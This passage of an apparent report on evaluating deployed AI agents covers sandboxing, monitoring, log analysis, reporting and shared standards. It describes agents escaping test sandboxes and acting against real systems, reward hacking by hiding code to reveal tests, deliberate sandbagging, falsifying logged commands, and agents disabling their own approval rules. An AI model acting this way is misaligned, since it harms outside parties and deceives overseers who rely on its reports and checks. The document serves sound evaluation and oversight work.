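AISI combined the two conditions because a real attacker has internet access and no classifier. Testers can recover much of that realism by putting the tools an attacker would download inside the sandbox. But OpenAI's package server was already a substitute for open internet access, and the agent got out through it. A fixed copy of the packages, with no onward connection, is safer. AISI is instead building finer network controls, which is a reasonable compromise if the agent can read from approved sites but can't post to them. Blocking posts matters because many sites that supply software also accept contributions from strangers.

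Testers also need to check that a sealed environment is actually sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself look for weaknesses, under close supervision and without internet access. These checks take time but barely reduce the test's realism. Testers can prevent name collisions just as easily by registering the fictional company's web address themselves, which is more convincing than using an address with an obviously artificial ending such as ".test".

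### Writing down the scope

Anthropic's rules require every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. The prompt should phrase these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, an instruction still applies, but a false claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation.

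There is some evidence that telling a model what is off limits helps. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. But AISI's prompt did mark some systems as out of scope, so a partial list isn't enough, and a model can ignore a written rule.

Telling the agent what it may touch changes what the test measures. The bank's programmers from the earlier example wouldn't think to tell their coding agent to leave the customer database alone. A test that includes this rule shows whether the agent obeys it, but is little evidence of the agent's judgment when nobody has mentioned the rule. Testers who want to measure that judgment can leave the rule out, but only in a sealed environment.

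The same applies to impossible tasks. Anthropic wants evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish. But real users do set impossible tasks, so it is useful to know how an agent responds to them. Anthropic has since built a sealed test of this, a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope.

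### Monitoring, stopping and notifying

AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The evaluation had no monitor of its own. Anthropic did not discover its earliest known incident, from January, until August, because its first review, of 141,006 runs, had left out the relevant transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone had collected the network logs from these tests and who was responsible for reviewing them.

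Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks a suspicious tool call before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor needs the scope of the exercise and the network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. One set of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning and accepted its argument that it was in a simulation.

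Ending a run early also prevents testers from seeing what the agent would have done next. In one of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself, although it carried on in most reruns. A stricter monitor would have ended the run before anyone could see the model stop. If a monitor ends 6 of 200 runs and misses nothing, testers can report that the agent attempted something out of scope in 3% of runs, but they can only say that it would have caused harm in somewhere between zero and 3%.

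Testers should decide in advance what ends a single run, what ends the whole evaluation and who can order a stop. They also need to know whom to contact. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it detected the activity. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, so testers can't rely on affected organisations to report an incident.

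Notifying people after an incident costs no realism, but most of the other protections do.

| Protection | Cost in realism | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas in place of live services | The agent may recognise a fake and behave differently | Which services were replicas, and how often the agent mentioned a simulation |
| No internet access | The agent can't fetch anything the testers didn't foresee | The tools supplied, with the score as a lower bound on capability |
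| Production safeguards left on | They hide what the model would do without them | Blocked attempts as well as completed actions |
| Scope written into the task | Users seldom state it | The exact wording, and the rate without it from a sealed test |
| A monitor that ends the run | Nobody learns whether the agent would have stopped or succeeded | Stopped runs, counted as attempts with an unknown outcome |
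| The owner's permission to test a live service | The owner may watch more closely than usual | Which owners knew, and when |

### Whether to cut these tests back

Anthropic's suspension of internet access is the clearest case of a developer cutting back on live access. The strongest reason for doing so is that these tests put people at risk without their consent, using models whose abilities the testers don't yet know. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment. It also says that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

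In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular argues that such findings show the need for rigorous testing. AISI wants to keep the realism its evaluations need but require staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

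There is good evidence that sealed tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal behaviour as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic later recreated that incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the simulation can't show whether the 30% rate is a fair warning about their conduct on the real internet or a large overestimate.

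The failed audits support live access less than they seem to. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Testers can build such an exercise in a sealed environment. Some of the most informative work on the incidents also came from rerunning saved transcripts with small changes, which doesn't require letting a model act on anyone's systems again. Testers therefore lose fairly little by cutting off internet access for models without their safeguards.

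The case for keeping tests off the live web is much weaker when the agent is in its production configuration and the developer plans to give it live web access anyway. If the developer never tries the agent there before release, users will be the first to do so, probably with less monitoring. A small trial on sites whose owners have agreed, with the product's safeguards on and a person able to stop the agent, would put fewer people at risk.

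## Checking the runs, recording the configuration and retesting

After the runs end, testers have to read the logs to find out whether the score reflects the agent's ability. A missing file, a faulty grader or a leaked answer can change a score as much as switching to a better model can.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a log should contain everything the agent received before it started, every model reply, tool call and tool result, and the final submission with the grader's instructions and decision. Incomplete logs are a common obstacle to log analysis. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether an agent cheated without knowing which rules it was given.

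How to search the logs depends on what testers want to know. If they want to know whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, they can flag far too many runs and check each one by hand, because the only serious mistake is missing a deletion. If they want to estimate how much a habit lowers the score, false alarms matter as much as misses. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example with a simpler purpose, using logs from a run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, to check that the test worked at all.

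OpenAI's playbook names five hazards to look for: broken tasks, refusals, contamination, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

### Broken tasks

A broken task is one that a competent agent can't fairly pass, perhaps because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. One sign is the same error message in many agents' logs. Another is that better models fail the task more often than weaker ones, which can happen when the answer key contradicts the written rules and the better models follow the rules.

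Kirgis and colleagues looked for such tasks in τ-bench Airline, where an agent must follow a written policy while handling a simulated airline customer's requests. They had results for 13 models, all in the same simple harness. The score, pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five attempts.

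The models' average score was 20.8%. Two judge models reviewed the logs using written rules, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

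The agents might not score 40.0% on all 50 tasks if somebody repaired the faulty ones. Half the tasks were faulty, so the agents must have averaged about 1.6% on those, and nobody knows how hard they would be once fixed. The search also began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises the average whether they are broken or just difficult. The checks by hand make this less of a worry, as does a separate review at Amazon, which flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them also on the list from Kirgis and colleagues.

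The judge models were much less reliable on their own. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged nine sound ones. A team that deleted every flagged task would have removed many fair tasks that agents found hard, which would have inflated the score. Judge models can narrow down what people have to read, but people should make the final decision.

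The best correction is to repair the task and rerun every model on it. If that isn't possible, testers can drop the task for all models and report the score with and without it. Some repairs are trivial. Kirgis and colleagues cite a hacking evaluation in which installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.

The same logs revealed a safety problem. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The online shop would want to know this before choosing a model for its refund agent.

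### Refusals and contamination

Some refusals are obvious in the logs because the model declines and the run ends. Others are easy to mistake for failure because the model stops working on the task without explaining why. AISI found that both kinds had caused it to underestimate models in a hacking evaluation.

How testers should handle refusals depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it measures how the agent behaves in use, refusals are part of that behaviour and should stay in the results. If it measures capability, refusals hide what the model can do, so testers should rerun those tasks on a version without the safeguards, if the developer will supply one, and otherwise report the refusals separately. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20 has solved 60% of all the tasks and 75% of those it attempted. The 75% may overstate its ability, because the tasks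 it refused may have been harder.

Contamination means the model saw the task or its answer in training, or found it during the test. Finding an answer during the test usually leaves clear evidence. In cases Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents found the solutions to hacking exercises in blog posts, and agents answering research questions opened the benchmark's own dataset and copied from it. Coding agents read the fix for a bug in the project's later history. Memorised answers are harder to spot. The agent may produce the right file name or number before it has looked at anything, and OpenAI recommends testing for this directly.

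Testers can cut off the network, delete the later history and rerun the affected tasks, but they need new tasks if the model has memorised the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends keeping part of the test set unpublished and comparing scores on the two parts. If the parts are equally hard, a model that does much better on the published one has probably seen it.

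### Reward hacking and METR's scoring rule

Signs of reward hacking in the logs include edits to the grading code, searches for hidden tests, and answers written directly into a program meant to calculate them. Testers should also check which of these runs passed. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it hardly affected the score.

If the agent passed many runs by cheating, the result can depend almost entirely on how testers score those runs. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

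The difference was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

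| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing four times and cheating successfully four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if testers discard the cheating runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. METR fits a curve of success against task length and takes the agent's time horizon to be the length at which success falls to 50%, so this task would fall within the horizon only if cheating counted as success. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time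 work.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs probably overstates it, since a model is likely to cheat most often when it is stuck. Counting them as successes mixes the skill being tested with skill at cheating. METR's standard rule is the most defensible for a claim that the model can do the work, but it depends on catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs, which several people then review, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes.

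METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is a better correction than any scoring rule. METR believes the harness's prompts and the task wording can also affect how often models cheat, so testers should check whether the instructions clearly ruled out the shortcut.

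Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut through a faulty grader may not exist. They are responding to the objection that such a win should count because finding an unexpected shortcut shows a real ability. The cheating is still worth reporting as a finding about behaviour, because a programmer whose agent games a test suite will be left with broken code.

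### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is the hardest of the five hazards to detect from results, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The clearest sign is in the model's reasoning. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some incorrectly. In another case it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and a tester looking only at the answers could not have known that it had considered it.

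Testers can check for sandbagging by asking the same questions with and without a reason to do badly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third, according to OpenAI. However, in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without the incentive, so it may have answered honestly partly because it suspected a test.

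Testers cannot rescore a run in which the model held back. They can remove the model's incentive to hold back and rerun the test. Otherwise, they should report the score only as a lower bound.

The logs can also be wrong. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July incident, which found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications of this kind. Testers should therefore compare the transcript with a separate record that the agent can't write to, such as the network traffic or the database's own history.

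### What a report must record

OpenAI's playbook proposes that evaluation standards require six entries:

- the claim the test supports
- the content of the tasks
- the tested system, meaning the model, its reasoning setting, the harness, tools and safeguards
- the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the setup matches the broader claim
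- the validity checks, and how confirmed problems changed the score

This list explains well what the result means but doesn't specify how much detail to give about the harness. Gertler and colleagues propose recording each of their eight components separately, along with the exact release, the model in each role, and the parts that may change. For every run, they also want a record of the configuration at the start, important changes during the run, and the state at the end. They note that Claude Code doesn't produce these run-level records itself, so testers would have to build some of the recording.

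HarnessCard, an earlier template, describes the harness once, when the results come out. According to Gertler and colleagues, it puts permissions and sandboxing in a single field, although the two can fail separately. It takes less work to fill in and is probably enough for a harness that doesn't change during a test.

Evaluators seldom fill in new forms, so the system in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers what is already public and marks what is missing. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of cases. The system can expose missing information but can't recover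 it. Its reproducibility check mainly uses settings such as temperature and prompt template, which don't identify a harness.

For a deployed agent, the playbook's six entries would cover most of what a reader needs if the "tested system" entry included the component list from Gertler and colleagues. ISED's guidance adds two useful items, a confidence interval and any conflict of interest. The interval matters because a score of 83% on 100 questions is compatible with anything from 74% to 89%. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of reporting a conflict of interest, as it discloses at the start that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on confidential information.

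The public version should omit details such as working attack methods, dangerous technical material and most of the test questions. Evaluators can give these to the developer or a government institute instead.

The bank from the earlier example might record its test of ordinary use like this. The product and all the details are fictional.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the agent, unasked, uses a password it finds to change customer records during ordinary work |
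| Tasks | 40,000 requests modelled on those of the bank's programmers in August; none mentions the password |
| Model and settings | Model K, version of 3 September; medium reasoning |
| Harness | TellerCode 4.1.2, automatic updates off; one agent, no helpers; compaction on; three retries |
| Instructions and memory | Copies of the system prompt and project file; memory restored before each session |
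| Tools | Shell, file editor, code search and a client for a copy of the database |
| Permissions and sandbox | Database changes through the client need approval; network access only to the code server and the database copy |
| Safeguards | The vendor's monitor, on; version unknown |
| Budget | 60 turns and 2 million tokens a session; one attempt |
| Elicitation | None, because the claim is about ordinary use |
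| Result | 2 sessions in 40,000, or 50 per million (95% interval 6 to 181) |
| Validity checks | 212 sessions rerun after a server fault; 31 refusals kept; staff read all 118 sessions in which the agent opened the file with the password, and 300 others |
| Changes during runs | The agent edited its project file in 17 sessions; testers restored it each time |
| Conflicts of interest | The bank tested its own system |

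The unknown monitor version is the weakest entry, because if the vendor updates the monitor, the bank may not be able to tell that its result is out of date.

### When a result expires

How long a test result stays valid depends on the claim it supports. If a model has broken into a network in a test, a later change to the product doesn't undo that evidence, at least while people can still get the model. A failure to break in can go out of date even if the product stays the same, because somebody may build a better harness. A finding that safeguards held lasts until the safeguards change or somebody invents a stronger attack. Rates of behaviour in use go out of date fastest, because they depend on the whole configuration and on what users ask for.

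Gertler and colleagues call a change material if it alters any of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. This includes a new system prompt, tool, permission or safeguard. Their definition is sensible for deciding what to record, but too strict for deciding when to repeat every test. Codex averaged nearly two releases a day during the period Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, and the bank can't run 40,000 sessions twice a day.

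Agents that edit their own configuration are harder to test, because the system can change during the test. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval rule for that tool. No single edit looks like a loss of control, but together they give the agent more power and weaken the checks on it.

If the product discards such edits after each session, testers can do the same. If it keeps them, restoring a clean copy before every run would hide the problem, so testers should let the edits accumulate over a long series of sessions and limit their claims to what that series covers. They should log who or what requested each change, whether anyone authorised it and when it took effect. They should stop treating the result as valid as soon as permissions, safeguards or checks change without approval.

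### Retesting only what changed

Testers can decide what to rerun after a change by tracing the route each tested harm takes from its cause to the damage. They rerun in full every test whose route passes through the changed part, and rerun part of every other test. If the results of a partial rerun differ from the old results by more than results normally vary between runs, they rerun that test in full too.

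| Change | Rerun in full | Rerun a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything | – |
| System prompt or reasoning setting | Behaviour in use | Capability and safeguard tests |
| Tool added or altered | Tests of harms the tool could contribute to | Everything else |
| Permission rule or sandbox | Tests of harms it should prevent | Behaviour in use, because the agent may read the rule |
| Safeguard | Attacks on that safeguard, and the harms it should stop | Ordinary tasks, to see whether it now blocks them |

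A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. Even if an update made the bank's agent misuse passwords ten times more often, a sample of 1,000 new sessions would still have about a 61% chance of containing no cases. The bank should compare more frequent events, such as how often the agent opens the password file or asks for approval. It can also run the old and new versions several times each on the 118 tasks in which the agent opened that file, plus some ordinary tasks in case the new version opens the file there too.

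Changes to the tasks call for retesting too. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after removing or altering tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

### When the vendor changes the product without notice

Vendors sometimes change a product without telling users, as happened with Anthropic's temporary bug in Claude Code. Testers should turn off automatic updates and save the installed version, so that any part running on their own machines stays the same. They can also save the prompts and tool descriptions that the harness sends to the model and compare them each day. This would catch a known form of attack in which a connected tool's description changes after a security review.

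Changes on the vendor's servers may not appear in those files. To detect them, testers can run a small fixed set of tasks on the live product every day and track the success rate, refusals, tool calls and token use. With 50 tasks, a broken tool would probably show up the same day, but a 3-point fall in the success rate could take weeks to distinguish from chance.

If something changes during a test, testers should split the results at that date and report the two parts separately, because a combined average would not describe the product as it was either before or after the change. When comparing two products, they should alternate the runs instead of finishing one product first, so that a hidden change is less likely to look like a difference between the products.

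When testers can't tell what changed, they should report the dates of the runs instead of a version number, stop using the old result as evidence about the current product, and apply the retesting rule as if the model had changed. A large customer such as the bank can avoid some of this with a contract that requires advance notice of changes and lets it stay on the old version until it has finished retesting.

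## Proposals for shared minimum standards

The bank can set its own rules for testing TellerCode, but other people can rely on the result, or compare it with the result for a rival product, only if testers follow some shared rules. Several organisations have proposed such rules, and the proposals are easy to confuse because "standard" can mean at least three things.

A minimum baseline sets what a test must include before its result counts as evidence about a deployed agent. For TellerCode, the baseline might require every evaluator to run some of the tasks through TellerCode itself. A common harness would run every vendor's model in the same software so that the results can be compared, whether or not any programmer uses that software. A common report format would let testers use any harness they liked, as long as they described it under the same headings.

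A test can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, an evaluator who tested only the bare model can still fill in every heading of a report honestly, and a vendor can test the exact product its customers use but publish only a score. The dispute over common harnesses settles little here, because it is about how to compare models.

### The baseline OpenAI asks for

OpenAI makes the most specific request in its playbook, asking evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to treat Codex as a "common floor" and run at least a baseline through it. Users are likely to rely on Codex, so a test that uses only a stripped-down interface could miss what they can do with the models. Evaluators can add stronger harnesses, and OpenAI gives them guidance on getting the best performance out of its models.

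The baseline checks the evaluator's own setup. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises in the evaluator's harness and 45% in Codex, with enough tasks to rule out chance. The 30% figure then understates what ordinary users can already do with the model, so it is the wrong figure to report as the model's capability. If the model solves only 25% in Codex, the evaluator keeps the 30% figure, having spent some money and a few hours on the check.

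METR found no significant advantage for Codex over METR's own harnesses. OpenAI's main evidence is that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which supports using any harness that has compaction. The baseline would mostly catch the worst cases, such as a model that can't find a tool for opening files in the evaluator's harness.

The request also covers claims about capability, which depend least on how closely the test copies the product, and leaves out the rate of misbehaviour in use, which depends on it most. OpenAI later found that the production harness and prompt could cut one kind of violation more than a hundredfold. That finding is a better argument for a Codex baseline in behaviour tests than the playbook offers for one in capability tests.

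A developer with a result like that has an interest in evaluators testing the model in its product, because the model looks safer there. Evaluators who measure behaviour would do well to run the model both in the product and without its protections. The first result applies to ordinary customers, and the second to anyone who uses the model without those protections, including the developer's own staff.

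Gringras recommends testing a model across the range of architectures its developer plans to use. This is broader than OpenAI's request because it covers safety and isn't limited to one product. His results show why a single harness isn't enough, since map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so.

The word "intends" weakens the recommendation, though, because a developer that sells a model through an API doesn't know every harness its customers will build. An agent may do the most damage in a harness that nobody planned for. The recommendation also needs a limit to be practical, such as covering only the default configuration and the most permissive one in wide use.

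### Guidance from government institutes

Government institutes have written more about how to run a test than about which harness to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside evaluators.

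The document excludes agentic evaluations, safeguard testing and propensity evaluations, although a test of how a deployed agent behaves usually needs all three. It mostly covers capability testing with existing question sets and automatic grading. The network says its practices also apply to many agentic evaluations, but it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two academic papers for harness design, sandboxing and agent reliability.

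The document's principle of external validity, that test results should hold in the real world, comes closest to recommending a production harness. Under this principle, evaluators should reflect the conditions of actual use "as far as is practical", which for a customer-facing application means approximating the real prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty of tasks. The document doesn't set a point at which a test is too unlike the product to count, so an evaluator with no access to the product could follow this advice and still test something quite different.

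The document is firmer that evaluators should record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice by the purpose of the test. It also says they should avoid tuning their setup on the tasks they use for the final score. An evaluator who tries six harnesses on every task and reports the best score breaks this rule. The document suggests using two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.

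The split leaves few tasks for the final score in agent tests, which often have only a few dozen in total. With 50 tasks, 10 to 15 would remain. An agent that solves nine of 15 scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 84%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Evaluators with few tasks could instead choose the harness using a different benchmark and keep the whole set for the final run.

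NIST AI 800-2 covers agents. NIST says the January 2026 draft is voluntary and deals only with automated benchmarks, and that guidelines for other kinds of evaluation will follow. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a public response, the draft treats the scaffold as a setting of the test protocol, along with budgets and stopping conditions. If so, evaluators who follow the draft have to consider the harness and report it, but they don't have to start from the one used in the product.

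The network takes three design principles from the NIST draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. These conflict for agents, because testing models in a shared harness improves comparability, testing each model in its own product improves external validity, and doing both costs more.

In its advice on preventing agents from cheating, NIST also recommends a more limited standard, in which evaluators standardise what agents may and may not use for each benchmark. For example, a bug-fixing benchmark might forbid agents from looking up the published fix. This makes scores from different harnesses more comparable without forcing everyone to use the same harness.

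The network offers METR's example protocol as further reading for people who test agents, so it has no more force than the rest of the document. The gap may close soon. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next round of best practices will focus particularly on agentic capabilities.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more force, because companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result isn't an accident of how the evaluators built the test.

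The external-validity requirement gives a developer good reason to test in the production harness. A developer that tests a coding model in a minimal research harness but sells it inside a coding product has to explain why the results should apply to the product. The simplest way to support that claim would be to run a sample of the same tasks there.

A test that matches production can be hard to reproduce because the product may change every day. The developer is well placed to solve this by archiving the harness, prompts and server-side safeguards for each test, but an outside evaluator can archive only the parts that run on its own machines.

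The Code also calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors. An auditor with too little access would have trouble judging whether the developer's tests resemble the product.

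### Why outsiders can't match a product by themselves

An ordinary subscription lets an outside evaluator run the production harness, which is often better than imitating it. But the subscription doesn't show which safeguards run on the developer's servers, when those safeguards change, or how many customers have turned off approval prompts. It also doesn't include unreleased models or the versions the developer's staff use.

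The evaluator's needs depend on the claim:

| Claim | What an outside evaluator needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model without its safeguards, advice on elicitation, and reasoning traces |
| Safeguard robustness | The live safeguards, permission to attack them, and notice of any change |
| Behaviour in use | The production prompt and settings, the share of use in each configuration, and realistic tasks |
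| Behaviour in internal use | The internal harness, with the permissions and monitors that staff have |

Developers already provide some of this. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used its models' reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5. The traces help detect deception or evaluation awareness, but they don't show whether a monitor would have blocked an action. Poor access can cause errors in both directions.

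Companies still make most decisions about access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise. That wording leaves the firms room to refuse.

One proposal would make clear how much access evaluators had. In January 2026, former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent audits, along with a paper that proposes four AI Assurance Levels. According to Fortune, Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much as happens today. The Decoder reports that Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", or strong enough to support international agreements. An evaluation that relied on a guess at the product's system prompt would presumably rank near the bottom of this scale, even if the guess was careful.

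AI companies' offers of access became much more generous in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the leading companies have promised to let embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, see how it trains, tests and deploys its models, much as an employee could. Apollo warns that these commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

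The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make these arrangements credible. Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff one on one. They should be independent of the company, safe from retaliation, and free to publish, subject to a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.

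Embedding an evaluator in the company would solve most of the problem of matching tests to the product, because the evaluator could read the system prompt, run the internal version of the coding agent and ask an engineer which settings customers use. However, the letter makes an exception for sensitive customer data, which may keep the evaluator from seeing real sessions, the best source of realistic tasks. For tests of behaviour in use, the company might have to replay the sessions itself while the evaluator checks the method and the totals.

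The letter doesn't specify which harness evaluators should use, so someone with full access could still just send single prompts to the API. Apollo comes closer to settling that question because it wants evaluators to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims, starting with claims about models that covertly work against their developers. If a developer claims that its coding agent won't sabotage research inside the company, the evaluator has to test the agent that the company's researchers use.

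The Forum also has a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a checklist for independent evaluations. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely, and says that some already have.

### Objections to a minimum baseline

A baseline that names one company's product may favour that company. OpenAI's request largely avoids this because it applies only to OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's models, the equivalent would be Claude Code, and for an open-weight model with no product, it would be whichever harness most people use. The scores wouldn't be comparable across companies, but a baseline doesn't require comparable scores.

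The objection is much stronger when the same product becomes the common harness. OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, the command-line version, as one option for comparing coding agents because it is open source and gives every model the same loop and tools. But Feng and colleagues excluded Claude models from their Codex runs because Codex discards those models' saved reasoning between steps. Including them would have measured this incompatibility along with the models, a problem that open source code lets rivals find but doesn't remove.

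Another worry is that evaluators and developers will do no more than the minimum. Evaluators are short of time, and a developer that has provided everything the standard requires has little reason to provide more. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored little more than half as high in the standard harness as in Claude Code. If an official minimum had been based on the standard harness, the lower score would have been accepted.

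The AI Evaluator Forum says that its list isn't comprehensive, and Apollo Research calls its own principles a minimal starting point. Such disclaimers probably won't change how busy people use a checklist. Limiting the claims that a minimal test can support would help more. A capability score from the baseline alone could count only as a lower bound, so a developer would have to do more testing to claim that its model lacked an ability. Assurance levels could similarly give companies a reason to aim above the lowest one.

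Small evaluators may not be able to afford even the minimum. The network says it hasn't decided whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, or what evaluators with few resources should do first. According to AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to establish which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with light testing and go deeper only if it finds something.

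A baseline can use a subset of the test's tasks. An evaluator with 500 tasks in a research harness could also run 50 of them in the product, adding about 10% to the number of runs. A sample that small would reveal a broken tool or a large gap in scores, but it could easily miss a gap of five points.

Rare misbehaviour is harder to measure with few runs, because a small sample will usually contain none. A standard could require evaluators to report the highest failure rate compatible with their results, instead of requiring thousands of runs. After 300 runs with no failures, that rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. A small evaluator could meet this requirement, and readers would know that the test hadn't ruled out a failure rate of one in 200 sessions.

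The larger tests still need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. Pooling the money would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it is testing. But the contributors would still share an interest in easy tests, so the fund would need managers the companies don't control.

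Products also change faster than standards do. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on its draft. At the rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured, Codex would have about 106 releases in that time. A standard that named a particular version would be out of date before anyone adopted it, and one that listed the required tools would be out of date soon after.

The usual answer is to standardise the method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, describes four stages for building an assessment to suit an organisation's goals, and covers agentic systems. Such guidance goes out of date slowly, but it gives evaluators more freedom to choose a convenient test. A rule such as "use the harness that most users have on the day of the test, and record its version" would last almost as long and be harder to get around.

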